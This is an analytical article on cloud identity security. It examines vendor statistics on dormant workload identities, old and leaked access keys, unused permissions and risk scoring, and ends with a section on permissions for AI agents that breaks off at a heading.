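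If Microsoft instead pooled all 174.3 million workload identities for 2023, the change of method could account for the entire fall. Suppose nine small organisations have 100 workload identities each, 85 of them inactive, and one large organisation has 100,000, of which 40,000 are inactive. The mean of the ten organisations' inactive shares is 80.5%, but only 40.4% of all the identities pooled together are inactive.

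Microsoft's definition of an inactive identity also changed slightly. In 2023, it meant one that had used none of its permissions in 90 days. In 2024, it meant one that "hasn't logged in or used any of its permissions". If a login alone now counts as activity, a program that logs in every night but uses none of its permissions would have moved from inactive to active.

The sample changed too, from organisations that had a risk assessment to customers running the product. A different mix of clouds could have contributed, since in the 2023 report over 40% of all identities on AWS were inactive, compared with over 70% on Azure.

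Mass deletion is possible but can't easily explain the whole fall. The 2023 sample contained about 105 million active workload identities. If the same number had been only 20% of the total a year earlier, that total would have been 523 million, and customers would have had to delete about 349 million. That is nearly 480 times the 730,000 unused applications that Microsoft removed in a large clean-up of its own systems, as described in *Securing our future* (2024).

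New identities could have lowered the inactive share without any deletions. If a company has 100 workload identities, 80 of them inactive, and adds 100 active ones, the inactive share falls from 80% to 40%. Short-lived identities have the same effect. A pipeline might create an identity for each test environment and delete it a week later, so any that exist on the day of the count have probably been active recently. Microsoft reports rapid growth in workload identities, but doesn't give their number for 2022.

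To separate these explanations, Microsoft would have to follow the same customers through both years and count how many identities they created, deleted, stopped using and started using again. If mass deletion was the cause, the number of dormant identities would drop sharply. If it was new identities, that number would stay roughly constant while the total grew. If it was the change in customers or method, the dormant share would barely move for customers present in both years. Testing the product's effect would also require a comparison with similar organisations that didn't use it.

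Microsoft published none of these data and has since retired the product. Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent analysis firm, noted that Microsoft offered no direct replacement of its own, which suggested the product may not have been widely adopted. It could still have helped its users, but it is unlikely to have changed clouds in general.

The 2021 figure is another reason for caution. Taken at face value, the three reports show inactivity doubling from 40% to 80% and then returning to 40% within about two years. Differences in measurement are a simpler explanation than a wave of abandoned identities followed by a clean-up.

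### Why workload identities linger

Unlike employees, workload identities have no leaving date, and Microsoft notes that they can gradually fall out of use. According to Sonrai Security, dormant identities were typically created for a temporary project, a test environment, an outside vendor or a single integration between two systems. The identity remains after the project ends or the vendor leaves.

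Often nobody is responsible for removing a dormant identity. According to Help Net Security, automated workflows create many identities without a defined owner or an expiry date. In its 2021 report, Microsoft found that more than 85% of organisations on Azure had overly permissive users and service principals left over from completed projects. Cloud services can also create roles that customers hardly use. Tenable found that most default roles for two of AWS's AI services were inactive.

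However, recording an employee's leaving date doesn't guarantee that someone will remove their access. In Veza's data, 38% of the identities that personnel systems had marked as inactive still had access to core business applications. Workload identities usually have no leaving date and no one responsible for removing their access.

Administrators who find a dormant identity may hesitate to remove it because they can't always tell which programs have it embedded in their code. Deleting an identity that a program still needs might stop a payroll run.

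In January 2024, Microsoft discovered that Russian state hackers had guessed the password of an account in an old test environment. The hackers then took over a test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used it to give their own applications access to employees' mailboxes. Microsoft calls the test application "legacy" but doesn't say whether anything still used it, so it may not have been dormant. Microsoft now advises companies to look more closely at the privileges of identities that are no longer in use.

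### A quarterly job and a recovery role

An identity can be inactive without being abandoned. Suppose a tax job runs on the first day of each quarter. Its identity would nearly always count as active under a 90-day test, but under a 45-day test it would count as dormant on about 185 days a year.

Microsoft announced in *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* (2025) that Defender for Cloud would extend its inactivity window from 45 days to 90. The product would also look for unused role assignments instead of missing sign-ins, and would no longer label identities less than 90 days old as inactive. Microsoft warned that the number of recommendations might change. Microsoft Defender for Identity, a separate product, lists service accounts as inactive after 180 days, so it would never list the tax job.

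The disaster-recovery role fails all three tests if nobody has needed or rehearsed it. With two evenly spaced rehearsals a year, it would almost never appear on a 180-day list. If a monitoring program logs in as the role each morning to check that it still works, the role counts as active in a test based on sign-ins but may still count as dormant in one based on permission use.

The test can also count an abandoned identity as active. If a forgotten script still backs up a closed website every night, its identity is active by any of these definitions. Dormancy figures therefore include some identities that companies need and omit some that they have abandoned.

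### Deleting or disabling an identity

An administrator can delete a dormant identity or disable it in a way that is easy to reverse. Deletion is permanent, so if someone later discovers that a program needed the identity, they have to recreate its policies and the rules on who may use it, possibly without a record of either.

Sonrai Security sells a reversible option, which it calls quarantine. The identity stays in place, but an organisation-wide deny policy blocks its access, and an approver can restore that access within minutes. Because the policy covers the whole organisation and exempts permissions in active use, nobody has to edit the identity's own policies.

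Sonrai's figure of six access requests per enterprise in 90 days includes requests to restore dormant identities. The average enterprise in its sample had about 6,900 dormant identities, so even if all six requests were to restore them, that would be one request for every 1,150 identities. The figure has the weaknesses already described, but it suggests that companies could do without most dormant identities.

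Disabling identities also has disadvantages. An attacker who deceives an approver can get a disabled identity restored with all its old privileges. Administrators also have to keep track of identities that may never be needed again. And a company that quarantines every dormant identity may report the same dormancy share as before, because the identities still exist and remain unused. A high share therefore doesn't show how many dormant identities could still be used in an attack.

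By September 2024, Microsoft had deleted 5.75 million inactive tenants (separate customer directories in its identity service) from its own environment, in addition to the 730,000 applications. A later Microsoft progress report gives a total of 6.3 million tenants. Neither figure shows how often a deletion broke something.

A company can also combine the two methods by disabling a dormant identity, waiting a little over a year so that any annual job has had a chance to fail, and then deleting it. The recovery role needs a named owner and an exemption from this process.

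## Long-lived access keys

A dormant identity can still have a working key. An AWS access key consists of an ID and a secret, which a program uses to sign its requests. Like other long-lived keys, it works until someone revokes it, even if the program stopped running years ago. Several companies publish counts of neglected keys, but they define neglect differently.

### Four properties of a key

| Property | Meaning | What an analyst has to find out |
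|---|---|---|
| Old | Someone created the key long ago | When someone created it |
| Unrotated | Nobody has replaced the key within the period that the company's rules allow | When someone created it, and what the rules are |
| Unused | Nobody has used the key during the observation window | When someone last used it |
| Exposed | Outsiders can get a copy | Where copies exist |

If a developer accidentally publishes a key an hour after creating it, the key is exposed but not old. A backup program might use the same key every night for four years from a well-protected server. That key is old and unrotated, but it is in use and may never have been exposed. An unused key can also belong to an active identity, because an AWS user can have two keys and use only one.

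To *rotate* a key, an administrator creates a new key for the same identity, installs it in every program that uses the old one, checks that nothing still depends on the old key, and deletes it. A key that nobody has rotated for six months is therefore more than six months old. If the administrator forgets to delete the old key, it still works, and a thief can still use it.

People have had more time to copy an older key, but its age doesn't affect what it can do, because a key carries the permissions of its identity. If the thumbnail program used the key of an AWS user with only the two S3 permissions the program needs, a thief who found the key after ten years could only read and write pictures. An administrator's key created this morning could be used to delete every database in the account. Rotation doesn't reduce what a key can do, since the new key has the same permissions as the old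 one.

The permissions behind unused keys vary widely. Tenable (2024) found that 43% of AWS users had excessive permissions on unused keys, but these permissions were of critical or high severity for only 16% of users. Tenable rates severity by what the permissions allow, such as reading data or escalating privileges, and by circumstances such as exposure.

### Datadog's figures on key age

Datadog's annual reports on cloud security cover thousands of organisations that use its products. For AWS, Datadog counts users with at least one active access key and considers only the oldest key if a user has several. For Google Cloud, it counts service accounts with keys that customers manage, and for Microsoft Entra, it counts applications with an active password.

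Datadog found that the share of AWS users with a key over three years old rose from 20% in 2023 to 30% in 2026. For Google Cloud service accounts, it rose from about 17% to 29%. For Entra applications, it fell from a peak of about 17% in 2024 to about 13% in 2026. The shares with a key over one year old changed less on AWS and Google Cloud.

| Identities with an active key | Key over one year old, 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (calculated) |
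|---|---|---|---|
| AWS users | 60% | 59% | 57% |
| Google Cloud service accounts | 62% | 55% | 59% |
| Entra applications | 46% | 40% | 34% |

The 2024 figures come from Datadog's 2024 report and the 2025 figures from a press release by Datadog (2025). For 2026, Datadog published the shares with keys created in the past year (43%, 41% and 66%), and the table shows 100% minus each share. This subtraction works for AWS because Datadog considers one key per user. Datadog does not describe the same rule for the other two clouds, so an account there with both a new and an old key might count as new, which would make the table's figure too low.

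Counting only each user's oldest key gives a higher share of old keys than counting every key. If 20 of 100 users have one old key and one new one, and the other 80 have only a new one, 20% of users have an old key but 17% of keys are old. Counting users is still reasonable because a thief needs only one working key.

The AWS percentages also cover only users with access keys. Datadog found that 76% of AWS users had at least one in 2023. If that share was the same in 2024, the 60% of key holders with a key over a year old would be about 46% of all AWS users. AWS users include employees as well as programs, so the Google Cloud and Entra figures are a better guide to workload identities.

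Many AWS access keys are unused. In 2023, 49% of AWS users with keys had one that had gone unused for 90 days, up from 40% a year earlier. The 2024 figure was over half, but it covers only users with a key more than a year old. Those users made up 60% of all users with keys, so at least 30% of all users with keys had one that was both old and unused.

### A rising share of old keys

The share of old keys can grow even if their number doesn't. Suppose a company has 100 keys, 20 of them over three years old, and retires 33 of the newer ones because its programs have switched to short-lived credentials. The 20 old keys now make up about 30% of the remaining 67, an increase as large as the one in Datadog's AWS figure.

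Datadog's figures are compatible with either a fall or a rise in the number of keys. The table starts with 100 AWS users in 2023, when roughly half of the keys across the three clouds were over a year old. Both examples for 2026 match Datadog's AWS percentages for that year. The real changes are more complicated, because keys age over the three years and companies create new ones.

| Users by age of oldest key | Under one year | One to three years | Over three years | Total |
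|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| 2026, if the number of users with keys fell | 29 | 18 | 20 | 67 |
| 2026, if the number of users with keys rose | 57 | 36 | 40 | 133 |

The number of users with very old keys stayed the same if the total fell to 67 and doubled if it rose to 133. Datadog publishes shares but not totals, so its data don't show which happened.

Some evidence suggests that AWS IAM users are becoming less common. The share of organisations whose employees log in to the AWS console as IAM users fell from 45% in 2024 to 37% in 2026. But this doesn't measure how many keys programs have. In 2026, the oldest key was less than a year old for 43% of IAM users, which suggests that organisations were still creating many keys.

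Good practice can raise the share of old keys. Datadog advises companies to block the creation of new access keys with an organisation-wide policy. If a company does this but keeps its existing keys, then three years later all its keys will be over three years old.

The change in Datadog's sample in 2024 could also affect the trend, as could a few organisations with thousands of old keys. Datadog averaged another measure in its 2024 report across organisations to limit the influence of the largest ones, but it doesn't mention doing so for keys.

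The fall for Entra applications may be partly because Entra passwords have an end date, so they can drop out of the count without anyone revoking them. This can't happen with AWS access keys, which don't expire.

These doubts affect the trend more than the level. In Datadog's 2026 sample, three in ten AWS users with keys had one that was created before autumn 2023 and was still enabled.

### Organisations with at least one neglected key

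Microsoft and Tenable count organisations instead of identities. In its 2023 report, Microsoft found that more than 45% of organisations had AWS access keys they had not rotated for at least six months. More than 50% had unrotated keys for Google Cloud service accounts, though Microsoft gives no minimum age for these keys.

Microsoft's AWS figure is surprisingly low given Datadog's results. If each key has a 50% chance of being over a year old, an organisation with five keys has a 97% chance of having at least one that old. Microsoft's figure makes more sense if many organisations in its sample had no AWS keys, or if some rotated all their keys and others rotated none. Microsoft doesn't state whether it excluded organisations that don't use AWS.

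Tenable (2026) reports that 65% of organisations have "ghost" secrets, meaning unused or unrotated cloud credentials. The web page on which Tenable presents the report describes these as keys "tied to high-risk identities", so the 65% would not include an organisation whose old keys can all do very little.

Tenable adds that "17% of these" are tied to critical administrative privileges. "These" most naturally refers to the credentials, because it directly follows them and an organisation is not tied to a privilege. *Tenable warns of widening AI exposure gap in cloud* (Tarre, 2026) also applies the figure to credentials, but only to unused ones, while Tenable's sentence includes unrotated ones. It is unclear whether Tenable calculated the 17% from all neglected credentials or only those of high-risk identities.

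The difference between credentials and organisations matters. If the 17% referred to the organisations with ghost secrets, 11% of all organisations would have a neglected key with critical administrator rights. If it refers to credentials and each affected organisation has ten, with rights distributed independently, about 55% of all organisations would have one:

0.65 × (1 − 0.83¹⁰) = 55%

Tenable found that 84.2% of organisations in 2024 had at least one access key with critical or high-severity excess permissions. In the same data, 16% of AWS users had an unused key with permissions like these. The two results are consistent, because at that rate an organisation with only 11 AWS users has an 85% chance of having at least one such key.

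Nuth (2026) describes the fall from 84.2% to 65% as a sign of improving security in *The State of Cloud and AI Security in 2026*. Nuth, who heads cloud product marketing at Tenable, dates the fall from 2024 to 2026, but Tenable collected the data from January to June 2024 and from April to October 2025. If the two samples are comparable, the fall took little more than a year.

Tenable's improvement and Datadog's growing share of old keys can both be real. An organisation that deletes its most powerful neglected keys and keeps the harmless ones drops out of Tenable's count, but its remaining keys keep ageing. A fall in the total number of keys would also help explain both results, because an organisation with fewer keys is less likely to have a dangerous one.

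### Leaked keys

The age of a key is a poor guide to whether it has leaked. *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* describes a test of already public keys by Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked secrets. The keys had surfaced between August 2022 and August 2026 in places such as code repositories, software packages and AI training datasets, and all had worked when the company first found them. When it retested 10,616 of them in August 2026, 88% still worked.

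The 2,903 working keys that had permission to look up their own creation date had a median age of five years. Old keys have had more time to leak, and attentive owners will have deleted theirs, so forgotten keys are overrepresented among those that still work. The median therefore doesn't show that a five-year-old key is more likely to leak in any given month than a new one.

The same selection affects Truffle Security's rotation figures. The 2,903 keys were all still working, so they exclude any leaked key that its owner deleted after completing a rotation. Only 13.7% of them had a newer key beside them, and the company concludes that the others were never rotated. Because completed rotations are missing from the sample, the 86% without a newer key doesn't measure how often owners respond to a leak.

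Truffle Security found 768 working keys that give full control of a company's AWS account. Of these, 526 belong to root users and 242 to users with the AdministratorAccess policy. They make up 94% of the 817 keys that Truffle Security could link to a business. The share is probably lower among leaked business keys in general, because it identified owners partly from account contact details, which root users and users with broad permissions can read but others often can't.

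Many of the other keys give access to accounts that are hardly used. The median bill for July 2026 was $0.03 among accounts whose spending Truffle Security could read, although nine accounts spent more than $10,000.

AWS can also restrict a leaked key without disabling it. Of 7,590 working keys belonging to ordinary AWS users, 12% belonged to users that AWS had placed under a quarantine policy after detecting a leak. These keys count as working because AWS still accepts them as proof of identity, but the policy blocks some of the actions they would otherwise allow.

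### Rotation and replacement

Microsoft advises customers to rotate keys every 90 days, and Tenable recommends every three months. A key stolen on a random day in a 90-day cycle works for another 45 days on average, compared with 30 minutes for a stolen token that lasts an hour. Rotation does little against a thief who acts immediately, but it stops a key from working years after it leaked. A 90-day limit would have retired most of the leaked keys whose age Truffle Security could read, since half of them were over five years old.

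Rotation has to continue for as long as the key exists. If ten programs share a key, rotating it every quarter means 40 updates a year, and a program that someone forgets to update stops working when the old key is deleted. If a developer stores each new key in the same public file, rotation does not end the exposure.

Short-lived credentials can replace a long-lived access key. A virtual machine can get them through a role on AWS, a managed identity on Azure or an attached service account on Google Cloud. Developers then have no permanent secret to rotate or to copy into their code.

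Attackers can still steal short-lived credentials before they expire. Datadog describes the Shai-Hulud malware, which spreads through software packages and looks for both stored keys and the short-lived credentials of virtual machines.

### Keys in deployment pipelines

Deployment pipelines often run outside the cloud they deploy to, so they can't get credentials from a machine there. Many companies therefore store a permanent cloud key in the pipeline's settings. The alternative, *keyless authentication*, uses a standard called OpenID Connect. On AWS, it works as follows:

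1. GitHub gives the running pipeline a signed token that identifies its repository.
2. The pipeline sends this token to AWS and asks to assume a role.
3. AWS checks the signature and whether the role's trust policy accepts that repository.
4. AWS returns temporary credentials, which the pipeline uses to deploy the software.

Datadog measured how organisations that use GitHub Actions, GitHub's pipeline service, authenticate to each cloud in 2026.

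| Cloud | Keyless only | Both methods | Long-lived credentials only |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 54% | 22% | 24% |
| Google Cloud | 22% | 13% | 65% |
| Azure | 5% | 52% | 43% |

On AWS, 54% of organisations now use only keyless authentication in their pipelines, up from 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025. The other 46% still have at least one pipeline that uses a long-lived credential, but that could be one pipeline in a hundred. The share of keyless pipelines may therefore be much higher than 54%, or lower if organisations with many pipelines have been slower to switch.

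Datadog identified the pipelines by searching audit logs for requests from GitHub's known IP addresses. This method misses pipelines that companies run on their own machines. It also detects only credentials in use, so a company that switches its pipelines to keyless authentication but forgets to delete the old keys counts as keyless only, even though those keys still work. The same keys would count as old in Datadog's figures on key age, so the share of keyless-only companies and the share of old keys can rise at the same time.

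### Static keys for AI services

Cloud providers have also introduced new kinds of long-lived key for their AI services, which let programs send requests to a model the provider runs. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the share of Datadog's AWS organisations that used these services rose from 13% to 21%, while the share rose from 17% to 23% on Google Cloud and from 11% to 16% on Azure.

Nearly half of the organisations that use Google's Gemini models have long-lived Gemini keys. Among organisations that use Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, and have Bedrock keys, 17% have long-lived ones. Azure creates long-lived keys by default with each resource for Foundry, its AI service, and 97% of organisations leave this setting unchanged. The Azure figure can't be compared directly with the other two because it measures whether keys are available, regardless of whether anyone uses them.

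Static keys are often unnecessary. For example, most organisations that use Amazon Bedrock do without them, and a program on AWS can call a model through the role it already has. Datadog recommends this approach wherever the provider supports it, including for AI agents that call models from the cloud.

Datadog's figures on key age cover only AWS access keys, Google Cloud service account keys and Entra passwords, so they omit the new keys for AI services. A company could therefore improve on that measure by deleting all its old access keys while its developers create permanent keys for AI services.

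Narrow permissions offer these keys only limited protection. If a key can only send requests to a model, and a program uses it to do so every day, its usage ratio is 100%, but a thief can still resell the access and leave the owner with the bill. Few owners of leaked keys would notice quickly, because only 9.5% of the accounts whose budgets Truffle Security could read had any spending alert.

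## What an unused permission adds to the risk

The permissions gap matters for security mainly because someone who takes over an identity may be able to use permissions that its program never does. Microsoft argued in 2023 that the gap lets attackers reach critical cloud systems through over-permissioned identities, but it gave no data on incidents. This argument, which most reports on the gap rely on, has four premises:

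1. Attackers will take over some identities, or someone will misuse them.
2. Whoever controls an identity can use all the permissions it holds.
3. Some unused permissions give access to something valuable.
4. Removing those permissions costs less than the harm it prevents.

The *blast radius* of an identity is everything that someone could read, change or destroy through it if it were compromised or misbehaved. Unused permissions account for only part of this. A backup program that has to read every database has a large blast radius even if it uses all its permissions. The risk that unneeded permissions add each year is:

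added risk = *p* × (*H*ₐₗₗ − *H*ₙₑₑ𝒹ₑ𝒹)

Here *p* is the chance that someone misuses the identity in a given year. The two *H* terms are the expected harm with all the identity's current permissions and with only those it needs.

### How intrusions begin

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) has two sets of figures on how intruders got in during the second half of 2025. In attacks on Google Cloud customers, they used vulnerable software in 44.5% of cases, weak or missing passwords and keys in 27.2%, and misconfiguration in 21%. In incidents handled by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, across the major clouds and online business applications, intruders first got in through identity problems in 83% of cases and through a software vulnerability in 2%.

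The two sets cover different kinds of attack. Many of the intruders on Google Cloud wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency, while 73% of Mandiant's cloud-related cases involved attempts to get data. Mandiant's 83% also covers much more than stolen workload credentials. Credentials stolen from people and programs account for 21% of cases, compromised outside companies for another 21%, deceptive phone calls for 17%, phishing emails for 12%, insiders for 7% and malicious software packages for 3%. These add up to 81% rather than 83%, possibly because of rounding.

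An attacker who takes over a vulnerable program can usually also act with the permissions of its workload identity, so the shift towards software flaws doesn't weaken the case for narrow policies. Coker (2026), in *Cloud and SaaS Environments Now Top Targets for Attackers*, reports that the security company Darktrace saw attacks extend to cloud permissions and non-human identities in the first half of 2026, but doesn't say what share of attacks involved either.

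Unit 42's 2026 incident report has an even higher figure. Palo Alto Networks writes that identity weaknesses played a material role in nearly 90% of Unit 42's investigations. The exact figure, 89%, is the share of incidents that involved identity in some way, such as through stolen passwords, hijacked sessions, forgotten roles or overly broad privileges. It includes incidents in which a thief steals an employee's password and uses only the access that the employee needs.

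The same report calls identity weaknesses a determining factor in over half of intrusions and attributes 65% of initial access to identity-based techniques. Neither figure measures how often excess permissions made an incident worse. Only 20% of the incidents affected cloud systems, so most may not have involved cloud permissions. Between 9% and 20% of incidents must have affected both identity and the cloud.

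These reports show that attackers take over identities, but they don't give a value for *p*. If attackers compromise ten identities a year at a company with 10,000, *p* is 0.1%, whether identity problems cause 20% or 90% of all incidents.

### What still limits a stolen identity

An attacker can't always use every permission in a stolen identity's policies. An organisation-wide deny rule can block some of them, and a network condition can reject requests from unfamiliar addresses. Short-lived credentials limit how long the attacker can use each stolen token.

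A breach in 2025 shows how much these limits can matter. Malicious code in Nx, a popular package for software developers, stole an employee's GitHub token. Google Cloud describes how a group it calls UNC6426 then took control of the company's AWS environment:

1. The group used the token to enter the company's GitHub environment, where it obtained the credentials of a service account.
2. With that account, it requested temporary AWS credentials for the role that the company's deployment pipeline used.
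3. The role could deploy new infrastructure, including other roles. The group deployed a template whose only purpose was to create a role with AdministratorAccess.
4. As administrators, the intruders read files in S3 and shut down production machines and databases.

The attackers went from a stolen token to full administrator rights in less than 72 hours. Short-lived credentials didn't prevent this, because the attackers could request them through the pipeline's normal login process. In another case, hackers whom Google Cloud links to North Korea used a stolen service account token to install a backdoor, which kept their access open after the token expired.

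An organisation-wide rule that stopped the pipeline from creating administrator roles would have blocked the third step. Google Cloud also believes that a network and identity perimeter would have prevented the intruders from copying data or shutting down machines. This is plausible if they worked from their own computers. But a perimeter has to let the pipeline in to deploy software, so it may also admit an attacker who runs commands inside the pipeline.

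The case shows what an attacker can do with a broad role, but not necessarily with an unused permission. Google Cloud calls the role overly permissive but does not report whether the pipeline had ever created roles for legitimate deployments. If it had created any in the previous 90 days, a usage report would have counted the permission to create roles as used.

### Why counting permissions misranks identities

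Suppose two identities each use ten harmless permissions. The first also has 5,000 unused permissions to list the names of resources such as buckets and machines. The second has one unused permission, which lets it rewrite its own policy.

| | Listing identity | Policy-writing identity |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions used | 10 | 10 |
| Unused permissions | 5,000 | 1 |
| Usage ratio | 0.2% | 91% |
| What a thief could do with the unused permissions | See what exists | Grant itself access to everything in the account |

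Both the number of unused permissions and the usage ratio make the listing identity look far worse. Listing resources can help an intruder plan an attack, but it doesn't let them open a file or delete a machine. The other identity can become an administrator, as can the identities Datadog found among virtual machines. Removing its single unused permission would close only 0.02% of the two identities' combined gap but eliminate most of the added risk.

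Yeboah-Duako and Datta analysed the source code of 789 serverless applications and found that 93 had permissions that could help an attacker gain more privileges, but only 19 needed any of them. Twelve applications had permissions that could help an attacker avoid detection, for example by turning off audit logs, and none needed them. The researchers categorised permissions by keywords in their names, so these counts are approximate. The counts also don't match the study's figure of 18.8% for unneeded escalation rights, since even all 93 applications would be only 12% of 789.

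A permission can also cover more resources than the workload needs. In 354 of the applications, or 45%, a policy granted at least one permission on every resource. Yeboah-Duako and Datta compare this with the breach of the bank Capital One, in which a similarly broad grant exposed more than 700 buckets. The usage ratio counts only actions, so it doesn't reflect how many resources a permission covers.

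### Scores that weight permissions

*View key statistics and data about your authorization system* describes Microsoft's Permission Creep Index as a score from 0 to 100 that combines an identity's unused high-risk permissions with the number of resources it can access. Scores up to 33 are low, 34 to 67 are medium, and higher scores are high.

The index leaves out many harmless permissions, but it could still give a low score to the policy-writing identity. Microsoft describes a high score as a sign that an identity has many unused high-risk permissions and access to many resources. The policy-writing identity has only one unused high-risk permission, which applies only to its own role. The high-risk category is also broad. Microsoft's 2023 report put more than half of over 40,000 permissions in it because they could leak data or disrupt or degrade a service.

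Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* says the index measures how much damage identities can cause. Comparing granted and used permissions can't show this by itself, because an attacker can also do damage with permissions the program uses every day. According to a notice reproduced by Devicebase, Microsoft is removing the index from the recommendations in Defender for Cloud. Defender for Cloud also looks for attack paths, such as a route from an over-permissioned identity to a sensitive database, and Microsoft recommends using these paths to set priorities.

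Parisel (2025), in *Scoring Azure permissions with metric spaces*, proposes a score that depends on the most powerful permissions rather than their number. It adds the highest weight an identity has in each of three categories:

- **Write:** 100 to 900 points, with the highest scores for wildcards over large parts of the organisation.
- **Action:** 20 to 90 points, for operations such as restarting a machine.
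- **Read:** 2 to 9 points.

The weights also rise with how much of the organisation a permission covers. An identity with 5,000 read permissions across the whole organisation gets 9 points, while one that can change who has access to a single subscription gets 400. That ranking is correct, but permission to edit labels throughout the same subscription would also score 400. The score therefore distinguishes reading from writing much better than it distinguishes harmless changes from dangerous ones.

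Parisel measures access to data separately, by how far it spreads across the organisation. Azure customers can arrange their subscriptions in a tree of management groups. The method finds the two places furthest apart in this tree where an identity can read or write data, and then the lowest point that both branches share. If that point is *d* levels below the top, the score is:

- 1/2²ᵈ⁺¹ if the identity can only read or only write
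- 1/2²ᵈ if it can do both

An identity that can read data in two subscriptions scores 1/2 if they belong to departments that meet only at the top of the tree, and 1/8 if they belong to the same group directly below the top. The score identifies access that crosses departments or countries, but doesn't account for what the data contain. Read access to two empty test databases in different departments would score higher than read access to every customer record in one subscription.

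Scores based only on policies also can't detect a sudden change in behaviour. In *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments*, Elsharkawy (2026) tested this with 534 controlled runs on AWS. The runs included 207 pairs with the same policy and environment, in which one run was normal and the other suspicious. A model given only the policy scored both runs in each pair the same. A model also given activity logs scored the suspicious run higher in 200 pairs.

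However, the correct scores came from a formula that already took behaviour into account, not from real incidents or analysts' decisions. The experiment shows that logs can help decide which event to investigate first. Deciding which permissions to remove still requires a policy-based score, because an attacker may not have used the identity yet.

### The cost of removing permissions

Removing permissions takes staff time and sometimes breaks programs. The table uses invented numbers to compare the cost of removal with the added risk for the two identities. The cost includes an assumed 1% chance that removal causes a $10,000 outage.

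| | 5,000 listing rights | One right to rewrite a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of misuse per year | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Extra harm if misused | $20,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Expected harm avoided per year | $20 | $2,000 |
| Staff time to check and remove | $200 | $200 |
| Expected cost of an outage | $100 | $100 |
| Time to recover the cost | 15 years | About 2 months |

With these numbers, removing the policy-writing right is clearly worthwhile, but removing the listing rights is barely so. If the chance of misuse were 0.01%, removing even the policy-writing right would take 18 months to recover its cost. Removal can therefore cost less than the harm it prevents for a few permissions in a gap, but not for most of them.

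Software that finds excess permissions adds to the cost. Microsoft charged $125 a year for each billable resource, such as a virtual machine, so a company with 1,000 of them paid $125,000 a year. An organisation-wide deny policy like Sonrai's can reduce the staff time spent on each identity.

To test how often removing permissions breaks something, Yeboah-Duako and Datta ran applications with the smaller policies their tool produced. In an emulator that imitates AWS, 24 functions worked with the developers' original policies, and 23 still worked with the smaller ones. On AWS itself, the numbers were 16 and 15. They attribute only one of the two failures to a missing permission and the other to random behaviour in the application. Every removed permission they tried to use was refused.

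These results suggest that removing unused permissions rarely breaks small applications, but a company with thousands of functions would have many failures if even one in a few dozen broke. Microsoft's *Phase 2*, a guide to its former product, advises companies to start with workload identities because their activity varies less from day to day than people's, though a recovery role is an exception. Sonrai's customers have also made few requests to restore sensitive permissions, which suggests that removing them causes little disruption.

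### Evidence from incidents

No published study appears to compare incidents or losses at organisations with larger and smaller permissions gaps. The link between the gap and harm is inferred from how permissions work and from individual breaches.

Palo Alto Networks describes attackers who used forgotten roles and over-permissioned service accounts to gain further access, but doesn't say how many did so. It also reports that preventable gaps helped attackers in more than 90% of incidents. Those gaps include missing logs and unevenly applied protections as well as excessive permissions, and the company sells products for all three.

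Unit 42 found that 99% of cloud identities have excessive permissions. At that rate, nearly every compromised identity will have them too, even if they make no difference to the attack. Measuring how much they matter would require comparing attacks on identities with and without them.

The mechanism is still strong evidence that excess permissions can make an intrusion worse, because an attacker can't use a right that an identity neither holds nor can obtain. How often attackers use excess permissions, and how much harm this causes, is unknown.

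To test how much unused permissions add to the risk, a study would have to measure the gap at each organisation and then follow those organisations for several years. Removing unused permissions should mainly reduce the severity of intrusions rather than their number, since it doesn't make a password harder to steal. The study would also have to account for other protections, because organisations that narrow their policies probably install software updates faster too.

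Investigators could test the mechanism more directly by checking which permissions the attacker used in each breach and whether the identity had used them in the 90 days before. If attackers mostly relied on permissions that the program used every day, removing unused ones would have prevented little of the harm. Incident response companies often have the necessary logs, but neither Palo Alto Networks nor Google Cloud includes this comparison in its 2026 report.

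## What the measurements imply for AI agents

An *AI agent* is a system in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out using tools and credentials. A company might use one to answer customers' emails, repair a failing deployment or look up figures in a database. In the cloud, an agent acts through its own workload identity or the identity of the person it works for.

Past use of permissions is less likely to predict future need for agents than for ordinary programs. The vendors' finding that workloads use a few percent of their permissions therefore may not justify giving an agent a broad role, waiting 90 days and cutting the role down to what the agent used.

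### What companies have measured on agents

Tenable found that 18% of organisations have roles that AWS's AI services can assume and that carry critical or high excess permissions. For 13%, the excess appears to be critical. Tenable's blog post describes the 18% as having AI services with "administrative permissions". If critical severity means administrator rights, as it seems to elsewhere in Tenable's report, that description fits only the 13%.

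These are shares of organisations, so they don't show how many agents have too much access. Tenable also found that 70% of the roles for agents on Bedrock were inactive, as were 73% of the roles for SageMaker, AWS's service for building machine-learning models. The Bedrock figure is more relevant, because a SageMaker role may belong to a training job that involves no agent.

Because 70% of Bedrock agent roles are inactive, their unweighted mean usage ratio could not exceed 30%, even if every active role used all its permissions.

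The security company Arrakis studied agents rather than roles. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' production systems over 12 weeks. Of the enabled agents, 76% had not run in 60 days and 44% had not run in 180 days. Hackread's headline, *Arrakis Security Report Finds 76% of AI Agents Are Dormant* (2026), leaves out the 60-day limit, which matters because some agents run only monthly or quarterly. An agent that runs once a quarter would count as dormant on about a third of days. But a quarterly schedule can't explain 180 days without a run, and 58% of the dormant agents had been idle that long.

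About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that outsiders could use to start them. A webhook is a web address that starts a program when it receives a request, and an unsigned one doesn't verify who sent the request. These agents make up about 19% of all agents examined. To misuse an ordinary dormant role, an attacker must first obtain its credentials or take over something that can assume it. A dormant agent already has its credentials, so an outsider who knows the webhook's address may be able to run it.

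Arrakis also found that 19% of agents used non-expiring keys and tokens embedded in their configurations. Static keys for AI services share this weakness. Many of the connections Arrakis studied lead to business software such as marketing platforms, so its results cover more than cloud permissions.

Tenable and Arrakis measured how many roles or agents are idle and how many have risky settings, but not what share of its permissions a working agent uses. Researchers have had to use figures for other kinds of identities. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a vendor's finding that identities use 1% of their permissions. This matches the overall figure in Microsoft's 2023 report, which covers people and conventional software.

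### Forty permissions, four at a time

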